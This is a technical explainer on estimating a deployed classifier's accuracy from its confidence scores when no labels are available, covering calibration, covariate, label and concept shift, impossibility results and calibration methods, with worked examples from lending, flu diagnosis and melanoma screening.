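# Judging a deployed model from its confidence alone when no labels are available

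## Deployment without labels, and what a confidence score is

Developers normally test a machine-learning model before release on cases whose correct answers, called labels, they already have. They compare the model's predictions with the labels and report a result such as "94% accurate". After release, or deployment, the model is given new cases, many of which have no labels. Nobody can mark the predictions on those cases right or wrong, and the 94% was measured only on the test cases.

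Offline evaluation judges a model from its logged inputs and outputs, without running a live experiment on users. With labels, this is mostly a matter of counting correct answers, but without them accuracy has to be estimated, often from the model's confidence. Confidence is a number from 0 to 1 attached to each answer and offered as the probability that the answer is correct. Like a weather forecast, it is useful for judging a model over many cases but of little use for judging any single answer. One dry day does not refute a 70% chance of rain, but only thirty wet days after a hundred such forecasts would.

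### Why the labels go missing

For some deployed models, the true labels arrive soon after the prediction. Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, give the example of a model that predicts tomorrow's stock prices, which its owner can check a day later. In most cases of interest, labels are harder to get. In medicine, labels after deployment are "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable", according to Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*. The same is true of banking and chatbots.

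A bank that makes a five-year loan may not learn of a default until the fourth year, after its model has assessed thousands of other applicants. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) calls the gap between a decision and its label the "blind period". It lasts days or weeks in card fraud, until customers report charges they did not make, and months to years for insurance claims. In lending, the bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, so waiting provides labels only for those it accepted.

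A medical scan can often be labeled by having someone read it again, but sometimes even a second reading is not enough. *The problem with the ‘truth’*, a 2026 article on diagnosing endometriosis, notes that the reference standard for that disease has historically been surgery, which has known limits. Doctors also do not operate on patients just to evaluate software. Labels may also be more reliable for one class than for another. In the mammography project described in *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* (2025), tissue samples supported the cancer labels, while the benign labels rested only on the agreement of two radiologists.

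Hospitals mostly lack the staff to re-read scans at scale. Chow, Lee and Wu (2025), in *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, interviewed 16 radiologists in Europe and the United States. They most often monitored AI by retrospectively comparing its results with the radiologist's report by hand, and lack of time and resources was among their biggest difficulties. The paper also cites a 2022 survey in which 58.4% of 185 respondents did not compare the AI's diagnosis with the radiologist's. The interviewees all had experience of AI or an interest in it, so an ordinary department may well do less monitoring than theirs.

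People can review a model's output without producing a recorded label. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Mayo Clinic runs 17 imaging algorithms of its own more than 10,000 times a week. Staff review the output of all 17, but for nine of them the system captures no formal record of the review.

Chatbot answers are the extreme case, because no routine process produces a label. About half of US adults now use AI chatbots, and roughly one in four do so daily (Pew Research Center, 2026). In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions, each shown with a chatbot's answer and a web-search button. The researchers made the chatbot wrong about half the time and used a browser extension to record which pages people opened. 82 participants consulted a source other than an AI for all six questions, and 63 never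 did. Whether the chatbot was right had no detectable effect on whether people looked elsewhere, but their general trust in chatbots had a large effect. Participants knew they were being tracked and earned a small bonus for accuracy, so people at home probably check less.

Asking users to judge the outputs does not solve this. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, quotes a workshop participant who expected users to ignore pop-up surveys, or only the unhappy ones to respond. Hired graders face a different problem, because much of what a language model writes has no reliable reference answer to grade against.

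What an operator can do depends on why labels are missing. If labels arrive late, the operator can eventually check today's estimate against them. If they are expensive, the operator can buy a few. If nothing produces them, someone has to decide what "correct" means and then build a process to label cases. Few seem to have done this, at least in medicine. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) included a plan for surveillance after deployment. The FDA observed in its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) that many AI devices still rely mainly on retrospective tests or static benchmarks.

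The operator still has the log. For each case, it can hold the input, the model's prediction and the confidence, provided someone arranged to store the confidence when the model produced it. Logs can reveal some failures. The Mayo team noticed that one algorithm's weekly run count had fallen to zero, and traced this to a changed description on the incoming scans, which no longer matched the routing rules. But a run count shows only that a model is running, not whether its answers are right.

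### Confidence and calibration

In a classifier, a model that picks one answer from a fixed list of classes, confidence comes almost for free. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, set out the standard recipe. For each class j the network computes a raw number z_j. A function called softmax turns these numbers into positive values that add up to 1:

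p_j = exp(z_j) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_c))

where c is the number of classes. The class with the highest p becomes the prediction, and that highest p is the confidence. If three classes receive 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the model picks the first with confidence 0.7.

Yes/no tasks need one more term. The positive-class score is the model's stated probability of "yes". Confidence equals this score when the answer is "yes" and one minus the score when the answer is "no", so a score of 0.2 means a "no" with confidence 0.8. Usually the model answers "yes" from a score of 0.5 upwards. A clinic that dreads missed cases might lower that threshold to 0.3, and a score of 0.4 then yields a "yes" with a confidence of only 0.4. By its own figures the model is more likely wrong than right, and the clinic wants the alarm anyway. (The literature is untidy on this point. Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues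 (2025), in *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence*, use "confidence score" for the positive-class score itself.)

The softmax formula does not guarantee that a model's confidence scores match how often it is correct. They match if the model is calibrated, meaning that 80% of the answers it gives with confidence 0.8 are correct and, more generally, P(correct | confidence = c) = c for every c. Suppose two models each handle 1,000 cases and produce the same confidence scores.

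| Stated confidence | Cases | Correct, model A | Correct, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 500 | 450 | 400 |
| 0.6 | 500 | 300 | 250 |
| Average 0.75 | 1,000 | 750 (75%) | 650 (65%) |

Model A is calibrated, so its average confidence equals its accuracy, while Model B is overconfident by ten percentage points at both levels. Nobody can tell the models apart without the last two columns, which require labels.

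Raw scores often look more like B's. Kivimäki and colleagues (2024) describe such mismatches as common, and Li and colleagues treat the overconfidence of deep networks as well known. So before deployment the developers need reference data, which are labelled cases kept out of training. Training cases would make the model look better than it is, because it was fitted to their answers. The developers can use the reference data to measure the gap between confidence and accuracy (there are several rival measures), correct the scores and set thresholds. The deployment data are the unlabelled cases that the model then receives in use. Any judgement from confidence alone assumes that what held on the reference data still holds on the deployment data.

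### Which errors, and at what cost

Accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct, and for many purposes it is the wrong measure. Suppose 50 of 1,000 loans will end in default, and a model answers "yes" when it predicts that a loan will default. Its predictions fall into four groups, which make up the table of errors, or confusion matrix.

| | Loan defaults | Borrower repays |
|---|---|---|
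| Model answers "yes" | 30 true positives | 30 false positives |
| Model answers "no" | 20 false negatives | 920 true negatives |

Accuracy is (30 + 920) / 1,000, or 95%. Precision is the share of "yes" answers that are right, here 30 of 60, or 50%. Recall, which doctors call sensitivity, is the share of real defaults that the model catches, here 30 of 50, or 60%. The F1 score combines precision and recall into one number that is low if either is low, and it leaves out the 920 repayments the model predicted correctly. It is twice the true positives divided by the sum of twice the true positives, the false positives and the false negatives, here 60 / 110, or about 0.55.

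A rule that answers "no" to every application would also score 95% accuracy, because it gets the other 950 loans right, but its recall would be zero because it misses all 50 defaults. Both Kivimäki and colleagues in the 2025 paper and Li and colleagues warn that accuracy can mislead in this way whenever one class is much more common than the other. The right metric depends on which mistake does more harm. In Li and colleagues' brain-scan example, a hospital worried about missed lesions should track recall, and one testing a filter meant to reduce false alarms should track precision.

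If a default the bank failed to foresee loses it $10,000, and wrongly turning away a good customer loses it $1,000 in interest, the model's 20 misses and 30 false alarms cost $230,000. The rule that approves everyone has the same accuracy but costs $500,000. Decision quality therefore covers how often the decisions are right, which errors occur, and what those errors cost.

A bank that acted on the model would refuse the 60 loans in the upper row and never learn their outcomes. Years later it could count the false negatives and true negatives, but it would still have to estimate precision.

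Estimating the table also requires a stronger form of calibration than estimating accuracy does. If a model gives 100 "yes" answers and 100 "no" answers, all with confidence 0.8, and 90 of the "yes" answers and 70 of the "no" answers are correct, then 160 of 200 are right and the confidence is calibrated. But the confidence would predict 20 false positives and 20 false negatives, when there are actually 10 and 30. Getting the split right requires the positive-class score itself to be calibrated, so that 20% of cases with a score of 0.2 are positive. Here the "no" answers have that score, but 30% of them are positive. Li and colleagues report that class imbalance produces this pattern, with too much confidence in predictions of the common class and too little in predictions of the rare one.

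### Three ways the data can change

Reference data come from the past, and deployment data may differ from them in important ways. For an input x and a label y, researchers distinguish three kinds of shift by what changes and what stays fixed.

In covariate shift, the mix of inputs (or "covariates"), p(x), changes, but the chance of each label for a given input, p(y | x), stays the same. For example, suppose a bank that used to lend mainly to salaried staff starts advertising to the self-employed. Its applicants are different on average, but a person with a given income, savings and credit record is as likely to default as before.

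In label shift, the frequencies of the labels, p(y), change, while the inputs typical of each label, p(x | y), stay the same. Dolin and colleagues give the example of flu, which produces the same symptoms in January as in September but is far more common in January. Label shift can distort confidence more than one might expect. Suppose 80% of people with flu have a cough, as do 20% of everyone else. If 5% of patients have flu in September and 20% have it in January, the probability that a patient with a cough has flu rises from about 17% to 50%. A model that learned in September to give these patients a score of 0.17 was calibrated then, but by January that score is far too low.

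Concept shift is a change in p(y | x), the probability of each label for a given input. For example, an email about a missed parcel was nearly always genuine until fraudsters began to send the same wording. Label shift can also change p(y | x), as in the cough example, so Kivimäki and colleagues (2025) add the condition that the mix of inputs stays the same. They name fraud detection as a typical setting. Concept shift also occurs in clinical practice when a new guideline changes which patients count as needing treatment.

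Real changes often mix the three kinds of shift, and unlabelled inputs alone generally cannot show which has happened. Covariate shift leaves a trace in the log because the inputs look different, but concept shift may leave none. For example, the fraudulent parcel email gets the same low fraud score, with the same high confidence, as the genuine one got the year before.

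## What confidence can reveal about accuracy, and what must be assumed

A model computes its confidence from the input alone, so a log without labels contains no direct evidence about the correct answers. To estimate accuracy from logged confidence, an operator has to assume something about how inputs relate to labels in deployment.

### Average confidence and accuracy

The most useful assumption is that confidence is calibrated on the deployment data. If it is, the mean confidence over those data equals the model's accuracy. To see why, sort the cases by confidence and let P(s) be the share of cases with confidence s. Accuracy is the proportion of correct answers at each level, weighted by the share of cases at that level:

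accuracy = Σ P(s) × P(correct | confidence = s)

Calibration means that P(correct | confidence = s) = s, so

accuracy = Σ P(s) × s = mean confidence

For Model A in the earlier table, both were 0.75.

Kivimäki and colleagues (2024) prove this identity and show that the mean confidence of a batch of logged cases is an unbiased estimate of the model's accuracy, meaning it is neither too high nor too low on average. The estimate is also consistent, so it approaches the true accuracy as the batch grows. If the n cases are independent, the variance of the estimate is at most 1/(4n), so for 500 cases the standard deviation is at most about 2.2 percentage points. The identity holds even if the cases are not independent. It also holds outside classification, as long as someone fixes a rule for what counts as correct, such as counting a price forecast as correct if it is within 5% of the real price.

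Mean confidence can equal accuracy by luck. Suppose a model is right on 85% of its answers at confidence 0.9 and 65% of its answers at confidence 0.6. With equal numbers of each, mean confidence and accuracy are both 75%, because overconfidence in the first group cancels underconfidence in the second. If the 0.9 answers grow to 80% of the total, mean confidence rises to 84% but accuracy only to 81%. A match on one batch is therefore weak evidence that the next batch will match too.

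No model is perfectly calibrated in practice, but small calibration errors cause only small errors in estimated accuracy. Białek, Kuberski and colleagues (2024) prove in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* that the estimate is off by at most the average gap between confidence and the proportion correct. In the example just given, the gap is five points at both confidence levels, so the estimate is off by at most five points, whatever the mix of the two.

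The relevant gap is the one on the deployment data, and measuring it takes labels. *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022) points out that anyone who had those labels could count the correct answers directly. The identity is therefore useful only to someone who has another reason to believe that the scores are calibrated in deployment.

### Calibrated on the reference data, wrong in deployment

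People usually assume that a model's confidence will match its accuracy on new data because developers calibrated the scores on the reference data. According to Li and colleagues, developers commonly expect the same adjustment to work on new data.

That expectation can fail even when the scores are perfectly calibrated on the reference data. Suppose half of the applicants in a bank's reference data are salaried and half are self-employed, and the bank's model gives every answer a confidence of 0.8. The answers are correct for 90% of the salaried applicants and 70% of the self-employed. Overall, 80% of the answers are correct, so the model is calibrated, and more reference data would only confirm this.

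Then the bank advertises to the self-employed, and they grow to 90% of applicants. Accuracy falls to 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.72. Average confidence stays at 0.80, because every answer still has a confidence of 0.8. The model's accuracy on each group hasn't changed, but this ordinary covariate shift has made the estimate eight points too high.

Cases with the same confidence score can have different chances of being right. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) studied this problem as "grouping loss" in *Beyond calibration* and found it in modern image and language networks, notably on shifted data.

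If the bank's model had given the two groups separate confidences of 0.9 and 0.7, average confidence would have fallen to 0.72 along with accuracy. A model that is calibrated within each group stays calibrated when the sizes of the groups change. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) proves more generally that a model calibrated across a rich collection of groups stays approximately calibrated under covariate shift, provided that those groups can describe which inputs have become more or less common. Developers still have to find the groups that matter when they prepare the scores before deployment.

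They also need inputs that identify the groups. If the bank never recorded employment status, two applicants with identical records could belong to different groups. When the self-employed become more common, the model's chance of being right about a given record falls, although the records may look the same as before. This is concept shift with respect to the recorded inputs, so whether a change counts as covariate shift or concept shift can depend on which inputs the bank records. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) gives missing variables as one reason why concept shift is especially common in tabular data, the kind banks and insurers work with.

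Calibration depends on both the model and the population it is applied to. Molas (2026), in *Jev can't be calibrated*, makes this point about Jev, a ready-made classifier whose maker, TypeSafe, advertises calibrated probabilities. Two companies may define spam the same way but receive different mail. Jev gives both the same probability for the same email and prompt, and that probability may be calibrated for one company but not the other.

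Researchers disagree about how often calibration breaks down in practice. *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* tested image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, on photographs of the same classes that came partly from another collection. Calibration became markedly worse. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, treat this as the normal behaviour of deep networks. Kivimäki and colleagues object that researchers have shown it only for softmax classifiers corrected with temperature scaling. An operator with another kind of model can reasonably hope for better calibration, but the objection is not evidence that the model will have it.

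### Why no method works for every shift

Garg and colleagues prove that, in general, no method can determine a model's accuracy on new data from the log alone. Without further assumptions, that accuracy is identifiable, meaning that an unlimited amount of the available data would determine it, if and only if the new relation between inputs and labels, p(y | x), is identifiable too. Estimating how well an arbitrary model does is then as hard as learning the best possible model for the new data.

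The proof for a yes/no task goes as follows.

1. Suppose the operator knows the full relation between inputs and labels before deployment, and the exact mix of inputs after it. Real operators know much less.
2. Consider every relation between inputs and labels in deployment that fits this knowledge and the operator's assumptions. If only one fits, the operator can calculate the accuracy of any model, by averaging its chance of being right over the new inputs.
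3. If more than one fits, pick two and call them A and B. For some inputs that do occur, the chance of "yes" differs between A and B.
4. Now construct a model that answers "no" wherever "yes" is more likely under A than under B, and "yes" wherever it is less likely. On all these inputs, the model is more likely to be wrong if A is true. On the remaining inputs A and B agree, so the model's chance of error is the same.
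5. The model's accuracy is therefore lower under A than under B. But the operator has exactly the same data in both cases, so any method would give the same estimate in both, and at least one of the estimates would be wrong.

The model in step 4 is contrived, so the theorem rules out only a method that works for every possible model. For one particular model, A and B may disagree about many inputs and still give the same accuracy. Assuming calibration on the deployment data makes use of this. In the bank example, it would mean that 80% of all answers are correct, but would leave open how the correct answers divide between the salaried and the self-employed. This assumption is weaker than assuming the whole relation, but we still cannot confirm it from the log.

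In the same paper, Garg and colleagues introduce average thresholded confidence (ATC), which estimates accuracy from the share of cases above a confidence threshold. They report errors two to four times smaller than those of earlier methods on their benchmarks. But they accept that ATC must also fail on some shifts, because every method relies on "(perhaps unstated) assumptions on the nature of the shift".

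Two of the shifts described earlier are restrictive enough to make accuracy identifiable. Under covariate shift, the relation between inputs and labels has not changed, so it can still be learned from the reference data, but only for the kinds of input those data contain. Białek and colleagues warn that their correction for covariate shift does not work for new cases from a region that the reference data do not cover. If the bank had no self-employed applicants in its reference data, reweighting the salaried ones would not show how well the model does on the self-employed.

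Under label shift, we can infer how common each label has become from the mix of new inputs, and then derive the new relation between confidence and accuracy. This works only if the inputs differ enough between labels to tell the labels apart. If fever were equally common among patients with and without flu, counting fevers would not help us estimate how many patients have flu.

An operator who knows that one of these two shifts has happened, but not which, may still be unable to estimate the model's accuracy. Garg and colleagues state as a corollary that no single method works for every kind of shift, because a method that is right under one kind can be wrong under another.

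*Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) proves that accuracy can still be identifiable when the labels and a few of the input features shift together. Where inputs and labels may shift together without such a limit, *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves an impossibility result for a related task, producing sets of possible answers that contain the correct one at a guaranteed rate for every class. Most methods still make the simplest assumption, that only the inputs have shifted and p(y | x) is unchanged. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes this assumption as common in performance estimation.

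### Two explanations for one log

A small example shows how much the choice of assumption can matter. A clinic's model uses one yes/no feature, x, whether the patient has a fever, to predict the label y, whether the patient has flu. It predicts flu if the patient has a fever and no flu otherwise. In the reference data, half the patients have flu, and 90% of patients with flu have a fever, compared with 30% of the others.

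Of 1,000 such patients, 600 have a fever, and 450 of those have flu, so the calibrated confidence of a "flu" answer is 450 / 600 = 0.75. Of the 400 patients without a fever, 350 do not have flu, so the confidence of a "no flu" answer is 350 / 400 = 0.875. Accuracy is (450 + 350) / 1,000 = 0.80, which equals the average confidence.

Some months later, the share of patients with a fever has fallen from 60% to 36%. Another clinic may have begun to take some of the feverish patients, whether or not they have flu. This would be covariate shift, because a patient with a fever is as likely to have flu as before. Alternatively, the flu season may have ended. This would be label shift, and the share q of patients with flu would have to satisfy 0.9q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.36, so q = 0.10.

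| Per 1,000 patients | Reference data | Feverish patients go elsewhere (covariate shift) | Flu becomes rarer (label shift) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever, flu | 450 | 270 | 90 |
| Fever, no flu | 150 | 90 | 270 |
| No fever, flu | 50 | 80 | 10 |
| No fever, no flu | 350 | 560 | 630 |
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Precision | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Average confidence | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

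The log is the same in both cases, with 360 answers of "flu" at confidence 0.75 and 640 answers of "no flu" at confidence 0.875. Average confidence is therefore 0.36 × 0.75 + 0.64 × 0.875 = 0.83. This matches accuracy under covariate shift but is 11 points too high under label shift, where average confidence rises by three points while accuracy falls by eight.

The damage to precision is worse. If the flu season has ended, three out of four "flu" answers are wrong, while their confidence of 0.75 implies that only one in four is. A clinic that gave antiviral drugs based on the model's answers would treat 270 people for an illness they do not have. But recall falls only under covariate shift, so neither explanation is worse on every measure.

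Outside information, such as a regional flu report, might be enough to choose between the two explanations without a label for any patient, because 35% of the remaining patients have flu if feverish patients have gone elsewhere, but only 10% do if the season has ended. The log itself can sometimes rule out an explanation. If the share of patients with a fever had fallen to 20%, label shift alone could not explain it, because 30% of patients would have a fever even if none had flu. The observed share of 36% fits both explanations perfectly, along with many others. If the relation between fever and flu can change freely, the model's accuracy could be anything from 0 to 1.

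Garg and colleagues give a continuous version of this example, in which the inputs for each label follow a bell curve. They overstate the result when they say that the two kinds of shift lead to different error rates for every model. If a fever occurred in 80% of patients with flu and 20% of the others, both answers would have a confidence of 0.8, and accuracy would be 0.80 under either kind of shift, however many patients had a fever. The bell curves allow the same exception if the two labels are equally common in the reference data and the model's cut-off lies halfway between the curves. The impossibility result still holds, because it needs only one model for which the two accuracies differ, and the clinic's original model is one. Even in the symmetrical clinic, if 36% of patients had a fever, precision would be 0.80 under covariate shift and about 0.59 under label shift, so an operator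 can get accuracy right and still misjudge how often a flu prediction is right.

### When only the labels change

In the clinic, staff could at least see from the falling number of fevers that something had happened. Concept shift can occur without even that sign. Suppose a company uses a model to send customer messages to one of two teams. The messages are split equally between two products, and on each product the model's confidence is always 0.9 and it is right 90% of the time. Then the teams swap duties for one of the products, which reverses the correct answer for half of the messages.

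The model is still right on 90% of the messages about the other product, but on only 10% of those about the affected one, so its overall accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.50. The log doesn't change, because customers write the same messages and the model makes the same predictions with the same confidence of 0.9. Any statistic calculated from the log, however elaborate, is therefore unchanged too. Adding a second model and checking whether the two disagree wouldn't help either, since the second model would also receive the same messages as before.

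Experiments confirm this. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) simulated pure concept shift in two domains and found exactly zero change in every indicator it tracked, in every monitoring window. In *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, Sanderink (2026) found that pooled uncertainty scores detected failures well on corrupted photographs (0.955, where 0.5 is chance) but only at chance level, exactly 0.500, when only the labels changed. These results follow from the arithmetic, so they do not indicate how often such pure shifts occur.

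Many real changes affect both the inputs and their relationship to the labels. Fraudsters who copy the wording of a delivery company may also send more emails than the company did, or send them at night, and a monitoring system might detect this. But it would be detecting the change in the inputs, and the size of that change may be unrelated to the loss of accuracy. Kivimäki and colleagues expect every confidence-based estimator to fail eventually under concept shift, so they restricted their own experiments to covariate shift.

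### Which assumption supports which conclusion

The table lists what an operator can conclude about the deployment data under each assumption. In every row, the operator has the unlabelled log and good reference data.

| Assumption about the deployment data | What the operator can conclude |
|---|---|
| None | How the inputs and scores have changed, but nothing about accuracy |
| Inputs and labels follow the same pattern as in the reference data | Accuracy and error rates on the reference data still apply, and so does calibration |
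| Confidence is calibrated on the deployment data | Mean confidence equals accuracy, but the split between false positives and false negatives remains unknown |
| The positive-class score is calibrated on the deployment data | Accuracy and the expected number of each type of error, and so their expected cost if the cost of each type is known |
| Covariate shift, with new inputs of kinds that the reference data contain | Accuracy and error types, after reweighting the reference data. Unadjusted mean confidence is reliable if the model is calibrated within the groups whose shares have changed |
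| Label shift, with distinguishable inputs for each label | Accuracy and error types, after estimating the new label frequencies. Unadjusted mean confidence can be badly wrong |
| Either covariate shift or label shift, but not known which | Two candidate values for each measure, which may be far apart |
| Concept shift of an unknown kind | Nothing about accuracy without labels or other outside information |

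Even the most favourable row concerns only the errors the model makes, not whether a better model could have avoided them. In their 2022 paper, Perez-Lebel and colleagues imagine a calibrated model that gives a group of patients a 0.6 probability of cancer, although some of them certainly have it and the others have only a 20% chance. Suppose there are 50 patients of each kind. The model answers "cancer" for all 100 and is wrong about 40 of them, as its confidence implies. A model that could tell the two kinds apart would answer "no cancer" for the second 50 and be wrong about only ten people. The first model's scores don't show that 30 of its 40 errors were avoidable.

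The same distinction applies to the losses from a model's decisions. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's decisions with the best possible decisions from the same inputs. It divides the shortfall into a part due to miscalibration and a part due to grouping unlike cases under one score. Recalibrating the scores removes the first part, but reducing the second takes a model that separates the cases better. An average confidence of 0.6 may therefore come from a poor model or from a good model with a hard task, and the estimate of accuracy is equally correct in both cases.

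## Preparing and checking a classifier's confidence before deployment

To judge a deployed model by its confidence, an operator has to prepare the confidence scores before release, while labels are still available. The operator chooses the reference data, chooses a score, fits a calibration map that turns the score into a probability, measures the remaining error on other labelled cases, and freezes the result.

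### Choosing the reference data

The reference data must be new to the model. According to *Probability calibration*, a guide from the widely used Python library scikit-learn, a calibration map fitted to training cases gives probabilities too close to 0 and 1. NannyML's *Data requirements*, part of the manual for a tool that monitors deployed models, similarly warns against using training data.

The reference cases should also resemble those the model will receive in deployment. NannyML's *data preparation* page lists two usual choices, the test set from development and the latest production data on which the model performed as expected. Recent data are generally better, but a lender's most recent loans with known outcomes may be years old. If an operator picks a period because accuracy happened to be high, the map will tend to overstate the model's accuracy. The reference cases must also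 go through the same software as deployment cases. If staff cropped the reference scans by hand but the deployed model receives uncropped ones, the map is fitted to different scores from those the model produces in deployment.

Holding back labelled cases for calibration leaves fewer for training. Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026), in *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, tested five calibration methods on 21 kinds of classifier and note that this complicates their comparison. The calibrated models had less training data, so a worse result could come from the smaller training set rather than the calibration map. Developers with a finished model and fresh labels avoid this trade-off, but they still have to divide the labels, for example into 2,000 cases to fit the map and 1,000 to check it.

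### Choosing a score

The usual score is the highest class probability. It ignores how the model divides the remaining probability among the other classes. One alternative uses entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. Li and colleagues scale it to run from 0, when all c classes are equally probable, to 1, when one class has all the probability:

entropy score = 1 + Σ p_j × log_c(p_j)

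Suppose a three-class model gives one case the probabilities 0.7, 0.3 and 0, and another case 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15. The highest probability is 0.7 in both cases, but the entropy scores are 0.44 and 0.25. The difference is useful only if the model is right more often on cases like the first than on cases like the second, and checking this requires labels. In a yes/no task, the highest probability determines the other one, so entropy adds no information.

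The energy score uses the raw numbers z_j from which softmax computes the probabilities:

energy = T × ln Σ exp(z_j / T)

where T is an adjustable constant. Adding 10 to every z_j leaves the probabilities unchanged but raises the energy by 10, so energy keeps information that softmax discards. The operator needs access to the raw numbers, though, and many models output only probabilities. Energy also has no natural range. Li and colleagues rescale it using the lowest and highest values and cut off anything outside 0 to 1. They left it out of their precision estimates for image segmentation, where a model labels every pixel, because it consistently did badly there.

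Entropy and energy have to be mapped to a probability before they can be read as the chance that a prediction is correct. They also don't indicate which other class might be the right one, so an operator who wants to estimate particular types of error has to make a further assumption. Li and colleagues assume that the remaining probability is spread equally over the other classes. The highest class probability is the sensible starting point because it requires only an ordinary log and, in a yes/no task, converts directly into the positive-class score.

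### Fitting a calibration map

A calibration map replaces each score with a probability estimated from labelled cases, without changing the model. Several maps work on the log-odds of a score p, ln(p / (1 − p)), which are zero at p = 0.5, positive above it and negative below it.

| Map | What it does to a score | Numbers to fit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Divides the log-odds by T | 1 | Cannot move a score of 0.5 |
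| Platt, or logistic, scaling | Multiplies the log-odds by a and adds b | 2 | Only corrects errors of one general shape |
| Beta calibration | Adds up a × ln(p), −b × ln(1 − p) and c | 3 | Still assumes a smooth curve of a set form |
| Isotonic regression | Replaces scores with rising steps | Depends on the data | Overfits small samples and creates ties |
| Class-by-class maps | Fits a separate map for each class | Grows with the number of classes | Rare classes have few cases to fit |

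With a temperature of T = 2, odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1, so a score of 0.9 becomes 0.75 and a score of 0.1 becomes 0.25. Developers usually choose the T that gives the lowest log loss on the reference data. Log loss is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability given to the true label. With more than two classes, developers divide every logit z_j by T before applying softmax, which never changes which class the model picks.

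If only 30% of the cases with a positive-class score of 0.5 are positive, temperature scaling can't correct the score, because it leaves 0.5 unchanged at any temperature. Platt scaling with b = −0.85 moves it to 0.3. The scikit-learn guide recommends Platt scaling mainly for small samples and warns that it can do badly when one class is much more common than the other. Users should also check which version their software applies, because some software fits the formula to the probabilities rather than their log-odds.

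Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. Suppose four equal groups of cases have scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and 10%, 35%, 25% and 70% of the cases are positive, respectively. The second and third groups are in the wrong order, so the method pools them, and the four scores become 0.10, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.70. The cases that scored 0.4 and 0.6 now have the same probability, whether the reversal was real or due to chance. According to scikit-learn's documentation, isotonic regression does as well as Platt scaling or better once there are roughly 1,000 cases.

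Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) ran the largest comparison of these methods, *CalArena*, with nearly 2,000 experiments on tabular data and images. They ranked the methods by Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. For yes/no tasks, the best on average were Platt scaling on the log-odds, beta calibration, and a version of Platt scaling with an added squared term. On older kinds of tabular model, the best method beat a rival about 60% of the time, and the raw scores did so about 50% of the time. On image models, the best method won over 80% of the time and the raw scores won under 20%, so calibration was much more worthwhile there.

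Manokhin and Grønhaug tested only tabular yes/no tasks and found that a method called Venn-Abers reduced log loss the most, by 14.2% on average. It fits isotonic regression twice for every new case, once with the case labelled "yes" and once with it labelled "no", and merges the two results. Beta calibration reduced log loss by 13.7%, while plain isotonic regression made it slightly worse. In *CalArena*, however, Berta and colleagues found that Venn-Abers barely improved on raw scores for tabular data. The choice of measure probably explains part of the difference. A few models that assigned the correct answer a probability near zero can dominate an average change in log loss, whereas the ranking in *CalArena* counts every experiment equally.

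Calibration can also do harm. In Manokhin and Grønhaug's tests, Platt scaling improved log loss only 49.8% of the time, and calibration generally worsened log loss for CatBoost, one of their strongest models. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026), a study of one dataset on customers leaving a phone company, found that isotonic regression worked best for four of five models. In the same study, temperature scaling failed on tree-based models trained with extra weight on the rarer class, where the scores formed two clusters. Because results vary, developers should compare several calibration maps, and no map, on their own held-out cases. This is easy in scikit-learn, which now offers logistic, isotonic and temperature maps as settings of the same tool.

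### When some classes are much rarer than others

Suppose a skin clinic's model answers "harmless" for 900 of 1,000 moles and "melanoma" for the other 100.

| Model's answer | Cases | Confidence | Share correct | Errors implied by confidence | Actual errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 900 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 45 | 72 |
| Melanoma | 100 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 40 | 13 |
| All | 1,000 | 0.915 | 0.915 | 85 | 85 |

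Overall, average confidence equals accuracy. Li and colleagues describe the usual procedure as choosing one temperature that makes these two averages agree, so a developer who followed it would leave the scores unchanged. The clinic would then expect 45 missed melanomas instead of 72. Changing the temperature wouldn't fix this, because one confidence is too high and the other too low, and a higher temperature lowers both while a lower one raises both. Average confidence would also stop matching accuracy if the mix of answers changed.

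Li and colleagues address this by giving each answer its own temperature. For class j, they choose the T_j that makes average confidence equal accuracy among the cases the model assigns to class j. They have to group cases by the model's answer because nobody knows the true class in deployment. In the clinic, T = 1.21 for "harmless" lowers a confidence of 0.95 to 0.92, and T = 0.21 for "melanoma" raises a confidence of 0.60 to 0.87. With only two classes, Platt scaling of the positive-class score can make the same correction, because it treats scores near 0 and near 1 differently.

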